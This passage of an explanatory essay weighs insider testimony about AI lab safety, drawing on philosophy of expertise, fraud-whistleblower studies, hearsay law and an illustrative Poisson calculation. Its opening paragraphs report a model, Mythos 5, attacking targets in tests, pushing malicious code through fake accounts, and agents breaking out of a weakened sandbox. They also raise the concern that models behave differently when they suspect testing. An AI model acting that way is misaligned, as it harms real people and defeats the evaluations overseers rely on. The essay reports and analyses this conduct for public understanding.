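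This excuse doesn't cover every case, because Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model seems to think nothing is real. That is sensible, since the model in the original incident could also have thought nothing was real, when in fact the people were.

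XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models do better. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. They could settle part of this with the kind of experiment Leike described in January, in which Anthropic made a model less suspicious and found that it behaved better. That result is evidence against the test-awareness explanation, but it came from an older model that was less capable and probably worse at spotting tests.

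Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. The evidence fits that description well, which is awkward for the companies because it is harder to prove that models are getting safer when they are harder to monitor. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic argue that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, since more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. Nolan adds, however, that when such models do stray, the consequences can be worse.

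The number of agents that break out of bounds matters as well as the severity of what they do. If a lab launched 20,000 agents and 3.1% broke out, that would be 620 agents, nearly as many as attacked Hugging Face. The 3.1% rate comes from a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, so the rate in a real launch should be lower. But if each agent became twelve times less likely to break out and a company ran twelve times as many, the expected number of breakouts would stay the same.

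## How much weight does insider testimony deserve?

Outsiders can't check how much computing power OpenAI gave the superalignment team, so anyone who reads Leike's thread has to decide how far to trust him. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined a general version of this problem, in which a layperson must choose between specialists who contradict each other. He thought laypeople could sometimes choose well without becoming specialists themselves, using five kinds of evidence:

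- the arguments each specialist gives
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified judges think of them, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Credentials don't help much here, because worried and hopeful insiders both have excellent credentials. The other four factors do help, though more with some claims than others.

### What insiders can see

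Alvin Goldman compared the layperson to a juror, who didn't see the crime but can find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight. In another of his examples, a driver rests in a parked car with his eyes shut while a bystander describes the passing traffic. The driver can reasonably believe the description until he opens his eyes and sees that the bystander is blindfolded.

Most employees of frontier labs see only part of their company's work, but even junior insiders can know more about capabilities than anyone outside. On 8 September 2026, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Axios reported. Some of its staff must have known earlier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes insiders who watch new models beat the most optimistic benchmarks at work, while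 many Americans look at their own experience of AI and wonder what the fuss is about. The insiders' advantage largely disappears when the company releases the model.

Research on corporate fraud gives some idea of how useful an employee's access is. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They went through roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Employees do well because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, while an outside investigator has to look for it.

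Employees seem to matter at least as much in smaller cases. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 2,402 frauds with a median loss of $104,000. Tips exposed 43% of them, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), and 55% of tips came from employees, according to the association's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026). Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24% of the frauds.

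All these researchers began with known frauds and asked who had exposed them. Someone judging Leike's or Robinson's claims needs to know how often employees who accuse a company turn out to be right. The research can't show this, because employees could have exposed 17% of the frauds and also made a thousand false accusations that nobody counted. It does support the idea that employees are well placed to notice wrongdoing. Fraud is also easier to prove than neglect of safety, because it usually leaves false entries in the accounts, while no company records how often it put other priorities ahead of safety.

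### Are the warnings marketing?

When companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics suspect either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing, according to Axios.

*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with American cigarette makers, whose executives met at a New York hotel in December 1953 to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to keep asking for more research rather than attack the findings directly. Kayser-Bril thinks the big AI companies respond to the threat of regulation in a radically different way, by flooding the debate with risks that may arise in the future.

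The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a related complaint in *Dear AI Companies*. He calls the warnings "doom trolling" and says the companies choose to issue them. He argues that companies can build useful, even revolutionary, products on today's generative AI without fear of moving towards existential harm, so they should explain what their products do and what they cost, like any other consumer business.

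Suppose Kayser-Bril is right about the motive. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a chief executive would warn about superhuman AI whether or not the danger was real, his warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, and people should ignore it. Many people who dismiss a warning as hype also mistakenly count it as evidence that AI is safe.

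There are also reasons to doubt that marketing explains most of the warnings. If frightening talk sold AI, all the companies would presumably use it, but Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, spent years ridiculing such fears. Amodei published his most optimistic essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024, when Anthropic was raising money. Neither fact is decisive, because companies sell to different customers, and a reputation for worrying about safety probably helps Anthropic recruit.

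Coxon and Pachocki were writing about AI systems that improve themselves, which their companies are openly trying to build. Newport is right that nobody needs to mention extinction to sell a chatbot, but a company trying to build self-improving AI would be concealing its own opinion of the risk if it followed his advice.

The marketing objection is also much stronger against some statements than others. Saying that a product may soon be smarter than any human advertises the product, so people have good reason to discount companies' forecasts of enormous power. They have very little reason to discount complaints about how the companies behave, such as reports that an automatic shutdown failed or that the safety team couldn't get chips, because a marketing department would try hard to keep those quiet.

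### Money and statements against interest

Former employees are harder to accuse of marketing, but critics suspect them of getting rich before speaking out. According to ifanr, one person on X responded to Robinson's essay by proposing that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience must disclose how many shares they hold and how much they have cashed out. A defender replied that accusations of hypocrisy only make more people keep quiet, because in America people without money don't dare to tell the truth.

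The proposed rule is good, though the people who demand it may misread the answers. Someone who has sold all their shares is a better witness because they no longer gain or lose when the price changes. Wealth may explain when people speak without explaining what they say. Owning shares in a rival or working for one is more of a problem, because the speaker may then profit from damaging the company.

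Such interests can have a large effect even on careful professionals. Alvin Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Readers should therefore discount a company-funded report that praises the drug, but pay particular attention to the rare one that criticises it, because the researchers had a reason to write something else.

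American courts use the same reasoning. They normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. The *Federal Rules of Evidence* make an exception for a statement against interest when the person who made it can't or won't testify. The statement must be so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

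The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994) concerned how much of a confession the exception covers. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car Reginald Harris was driving. Harris admitted knowing about the cocaine and told an agent that it belonged to Fredel Williamson. He then refused to testify, so the agent repeated his story at Williamson's trial, which ended in a conviction.

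Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for the Court that judges must consider each remark in a confession separately. Harris's admission that he knew about the cocaine was believable because it gave up his only possible defence. Naming Williamson, however, may have helped him, since minor members of a conspiracy often get shorter sentences, especially if they help to catch the leaders. The damaging remarks did not make the convenient ones more credible. O'Connor noted that liars often mix in some truth to seem credible, and Harris had lied in his first account about where the drugs were going.

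This courtroom method is also useful for reading AI researchers' posts. Its main limitation is that it tests whether people mean what they say, and sincere people are often mistaken. If a researcher gave up a fortune to warn of human extinction, that would prove he believed the warning without proving that extinction will happen.

### Testing Coxon and the executives

Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left before any of his shares vested. Giving up the shares was a real sacrifice, but he would have lost them by resigning even if he had said nothing. The sacrifice is therefore good evidence that he no longer wanted to do the work, but weaker evidence for any particular claim in his thread.

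He also kept his OpenAI shares, so his remarks need to be judged separately, as Harris's did. When he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he risked lowering the value of his stake, which makes the half of the accusation about OpenAI a statement against interest. The half about Anthropic was not, because it hurt OpenAI's main rival, and most of what he wrote in detail was about Anthropic. If the marketing theory is right, his talk of superhuman AI may have raised OpenAI's value along with other companies', so his forecasts don't count as statements against interest either.

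None of this means Coxon was thinking about his shares, and the sums may be small compared with what he gave up. But he also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. That remark passes the test more easily, because it weakened his own story and helped a company he had attacked the day before. A lawyer may have advised him to be careful, but of his remarks about Anthropic's conduct, it is still the one he had least reason to invent.

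Amodei's statements need the same sorting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release. Vetting could delay Anthropic's own launches, but a rich company with a large safety staff can handle vetting more easily than a small competitor, so the proposal may well serve his interests. He has also admitted that developers don't understand how their own models work. Customers and investors would prefer to hear the opposite, so the admission deserves more trust than the proposal that goes with it.

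*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and then published a plan to keep building. Amodei and Coxon disagree about at least one important fact, namely what rivals and governments would do if Anthropic slowed down, so the blogger goes too far in concluding that their disagreement was never about the facts. Still, it was against Amodei's interests to agree with a man who had just accused his company of gambling with people's lives, which makes his agreement about the danger more believable.

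The closest parallel to Harris's story about Williamson is what executives say about competition. An executive who says the company is moving too fast because its rivals leave it no choice is making an admission and shifting the blame. People should give weight to the admission, but they need separate evidence before accepting the excuse.

### Do safety teams hire people who are already worried?

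Many alignment researchers were worried about AI before they joined a lab, and often applied because of that worry. If they would have been worried whatever they found there, their worry isn't evidence of what they found. Alvin Goldman argues that a whole field can also share a bias, for example by habitually exaggerating its results to attract funding. Outsiders then have trouble detecting the bias, because the people best qualified to judge the field belong to it.

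Coxon was a pretraining researcher, so no safety team had selected him for his fears, which gives his testimony slightly more weight. But he had chosen Anthropic for its reputation for safety, so he was not a random member of staff.

A better reply is to look at what changed after people were hired. In July 2023, Leike already thought that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and he was pleased with the computing power OpenAI had promised. Ten months later he resigned, complaining that his team had struggled to get it. He was worried on both dates, so his change of attitude was probably due to something that happened at OpenAI in between. By January 2026 he was more optimistic about alignment than ever before, so he could evidently change his mind in either direction.

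Selection can also work the other way. Some of the people most alarmed by AI refuse to work at a frontier lab, and others leave early. The staff who remain have usually decided that building the technology is acceptable, and many are getting rich from it. The average opinion inside a lab could therefore be too gloomy or too cheerful, and nobody has measured which.

### Are colleagues repeating one another?

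Hubinger, Marks and Benton all supported Coxon's account, but Alvin Goldman shows that extra witnesses may add no evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand such followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, even if he is usually right.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let *H* be some claim, and let *X* and *Y* be two experts who believe it. Hearing from *X* alone gives a likelihood ratio of

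P(*X* believes *H*, if *H* is true) ÷ P(*X* believes *H*, if *H* is false).

Hearing that *Y* agrees multiplies this by a second ratio:

P(*Y* agrees with *X*, if *H* is true) ÷ P(*Y* agrees with *X*, if *H* is false).

If *Y* blindly follows *X*, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so the ratio is 1 and *Y* adds nothing. *Y* also adds nothing by agreeing with *X* 80% or 40% of the time, if that rate is the same whether *H* is true or false. *Y*'s agreement is extra evidence only if *Y* is more likely to agree when *X* is right than when *X* is wrong. People can meet this condition by learning the facts independently, or by looking for flaws in *X*'s reasons before accepting them.

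Hubinger works on alignment and had written before Coxon joined Anthropic that it was unsolved, which means he didn't get his view from Coxon. But Hubinger, Marks and Benton had discussed the subject with one another, so their three statements that AI may cause extinction probably deserve only a little more weight than one would.

Insiders are much better witnesses to Coxon's other claim, that his colleagues are afraid. Each is an authority on their own fear, and people who pick up a belief from one another still hold it. The objection that insiders echo one another therefore seriously weakens the case that extinction is likely, but it barely affects the case that people at Anthropic think it is.

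Coxon's audience adds no evidence for either. His thread had 169 million views by the middle of September, by paddo's count. Lichtenberg gives 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's resignation letter after two days. He explains the difference partly by public anger over data centres, which had made people readier to hear bad news about AI, and partly by what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of the thread, which matters politically, but he had learned of it the same way everybody else did.

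Dyck and colleagues faced a similar problem when they counted whistleblowers, because the press often gives that name to someone who supplied details after the story had begun to come out. In the Enron scandal, the press gave it to Sherron Watkins, an employee, but the three economists credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal*, which had started the process. By their standard, Coxon exposed very little. According to Gizmodo, he has acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. Saunders described specific weaknesses in OpenAI's security to the Senate, which gave the public more information it could not have found elsewhere, although far fewer people heard him.

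### Why do most employees say nothing?

Most people at the frontier labs have never complained in public. Only about 4% of staff at the three largest labs had signed "Pacing the Frontier" when Trask counted, even though signing was easy. A sceptic could reasonably ask why thousands of intelligent people are keeping quiet if things are so bad.

Employees of dishonest companies mostly keep quiet too. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only one-third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The estimate comes from former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm whose collapse brought those companies extra scrutiny, which made existing frauds more likely to surface. If employees expose 17% of the frauds that come to light, they expose only about 6% of all frauds, though this is a rough figure because the two estimates come from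 different samples.

The three economists' earlier work suggests why. Of the employees who blew the whistle under their own names, 82% alleged they were fired, quit under duress or saw their duties change significantly. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Many whistleblowers said they wouldn't do it again.

Money makes employees considerably more likely to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The government is often the victim of healthcare fraud, and American law lets whistleblowers in such cases claim 15–30% of what it recovers. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. The study found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron, had any effect. If AI employees behave similarly, laws that only forbid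 retaliation may prompt fewer of them to speak up than the laws' sponsors hope.

Employees who think their company is careful can say so at no risk, so their silence is harder to explain by fear. Some have said so, including Schulman when he left OpenAI. But the best-known replies to Coxon from Anthropic's own safety researchers supported him. This is only mild evidence in his favour, since people rarely go online to say that their workplace is fine.

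### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented to show how complaints and silence should affect a person's opinion.

Suppose there are two kinds of AI company. A neglectful one produces an average of 2 public complaints a year about safety, and a careful one produces 0.6, because even good employers have some unhappy staff. Suppose also that complaints are independent and arrive at a steady average rate. They then follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *n* complaints in a year, when the average is *λ*, is

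*e*^(−*λ*) × *λ*ⁿ ÷ *n*!

The likelihood ratio for *n* complaints is this probability for the neglectful company divided by the same probability for the careful one. The *n*! cancels, leaving

(2 ÷ 0.6)ⁿ × *e*^(−1.4), or about 3.33ⁿ × 0.247.

The probability of at least one complaint is one minus the probability of none. That gives 1 − *e*^(−2) = 0.865 for the neglectful company and 1 − *e*^(−0.6) = 0.451 for the careful one.

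Multiplying the odds someone held before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives their new odds. Someone who starts with even odds, 1 to 1, and sees evidence with a ratio of *r* ends up with odds of *r* to 1, a probability of *r* ÷ (1 + *r*).

| What outsiders see in one year | Likelihood ratio | Probability of neglect, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one complaint | 0.865 ÷ 0.451 ≈ 1.9 | 66% |
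| Exactly five independent complaints | 411.5 × 0.247 ≈ 101 | 99% |
| Five complaints that amount to two independent voices | 11.1 × 0.247 ≈ 2.7 | 73% |
| No complaints | *e*^(−1.4) ≈ 0.25 | 20% |
| No complaints, when contracts suppress nine in ten | *e*^(−0.14) ≈ 0.87 | 47% |

Learning only that somebody has complained is weak evidence of neglect, because a careful company also gets a complaint in 45% of years. Exactly one complaint is slightly reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of 3.33 × 0.247, or about 0.82, because a neglectful company would usually have had more.

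Five independent complaints are nearly conclusive, but they lose most of that strength if the five people amount to only two independent sources. Adding a third independent source would raise the ratio from 2.7 to about 9, and the probability of neglect from 73% to 90%. A journalist therefore learns more by finding one witness from a different team than by finding three more friends of the first witness.

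Silence is fairly good evidence of care if people are free to speak. Contracts that suppress nine in ten complaints cut the averages to 0.2 and 0.06, and outsiders can then learn almost nothing from silence. OpenAI's old exit terms may have had a similar effect, though nobody knows how many complaints they prevented. Suppressing nine in ten complaints also makes any that get out more significant. A single complaint then has a ratio of 3.33 × 0.87, or about 2.9, instead of 0.82.

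The calculation assumes that both kinds of company suppress complaints equally. If only neglectful companies suppressed them, their average would fall to 0.2 while the average for careful companies stayed at 0.6. Silence would then be *e*^(0.4), or about 1.5, times as likely from a neglectful company as from a careful one, so it would count slightly against a company.

The size of the company also matters. If a company tripled its staff and complaints rose in proportion, the averages would be 6 and 1.8, and five independent complaints would have a ratio of about 6 instead of 101. OpenAI's staff has more than tripled since late 2024. People who count its critics without allowing for this growth will think the company is getting worse even if it isn't.

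### How much weight each kind of claim deserves

Technical claims require the least trust in the speaker, because outside specialists can check most of them. Alvin Goldman suggests that laypeople who can't follow the details watch how the debate goes. If one side keeps answering objections and the other never manages to, the first side probably knows more. Insiders have said for years that no lab can reliably align a system much smarter than people, and no lab has answered by producing a method, though each would gain enormously from having one. Employees of rival companies agree on this, and executives who say it are criticising their own product. The claim that no such method exists yet therefore deserves a lot of weight. Insider testimony adds most when it concerns models that outsiders haven't used.

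Outsiders have little besides testimony for judging claims about resources. Testimony from one person who saw the chip allocations is worth more than a letter signed by a thousand people. Because nearly every team wants more chips, the best witness would be someone without a team that needs them, such as the manager who divided up the computing power. Leike had at least given up the budget he was complaining about, though he soon had an incentive to please a new employer. His testimony deserves moderate weight, and it would deserve much more if anyone outside the superalignment team confirmed it.

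The invented example fits priority claims best, because they are about whether a company is neglectful or careful. Their weight depends mainly on whether the speaker was present. "Executives told us that tests had to move fast so that models could ship" describes an event, and even one person's first-hand account of it deserves substantial weight. "Safety took a back seat" is an impression, which becomes convincing only when several people from different parts of the company share it. Second-hand stories deserve much less weight, as Sutskever acknowledged after relying on one in his memo.

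Employees are good witnesses to the competitive pressure they feel and the reasons their managers give for hurrying, but not to what a rival would do if their own company stopped, since they don't work for the rival. Executives know more about competitors, but they also have more reason to use competition as an excuse for hurrying. Altman's promise of earlier launches after DeepSeek's success is better evidence about the race than either group's opinions.

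Forecasts deserve the least weight, even when they come from experts. Armstrong (1981), in *How Expert Are the Experts?*, reviewed dozens of studies of prediction and concluded that there was "no such thing as a reliable seer". He was writing about people such as economists and stock analysts, who at least regularly find out when they are wrong.

Alvin Goldman is more hopeful about forecasters with a track record. Ordinary people can't calculate when the next eclipse will be, but they can see whether an astronomer's prediction came true. Insiders are beginning to build such a record on capabilities. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of creating an "automated research intern", Axios reported. The company was judging its own work, which makes this weaker evidence than an eclipse anyone can see, but people should still take its next prediction of that kind more seriously.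 The record doesn't carry over to forecasts of human extinction, because none has ever been confirmed and nobody would survive to confirm one.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside a lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outside the labs it sounds like a measurement, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hubinger's figure is much closer to the shorthand, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. People who hear it as "we can't rule this out" lose very little of what he knows, and they may still find it alarming that a developer can't rule it out.
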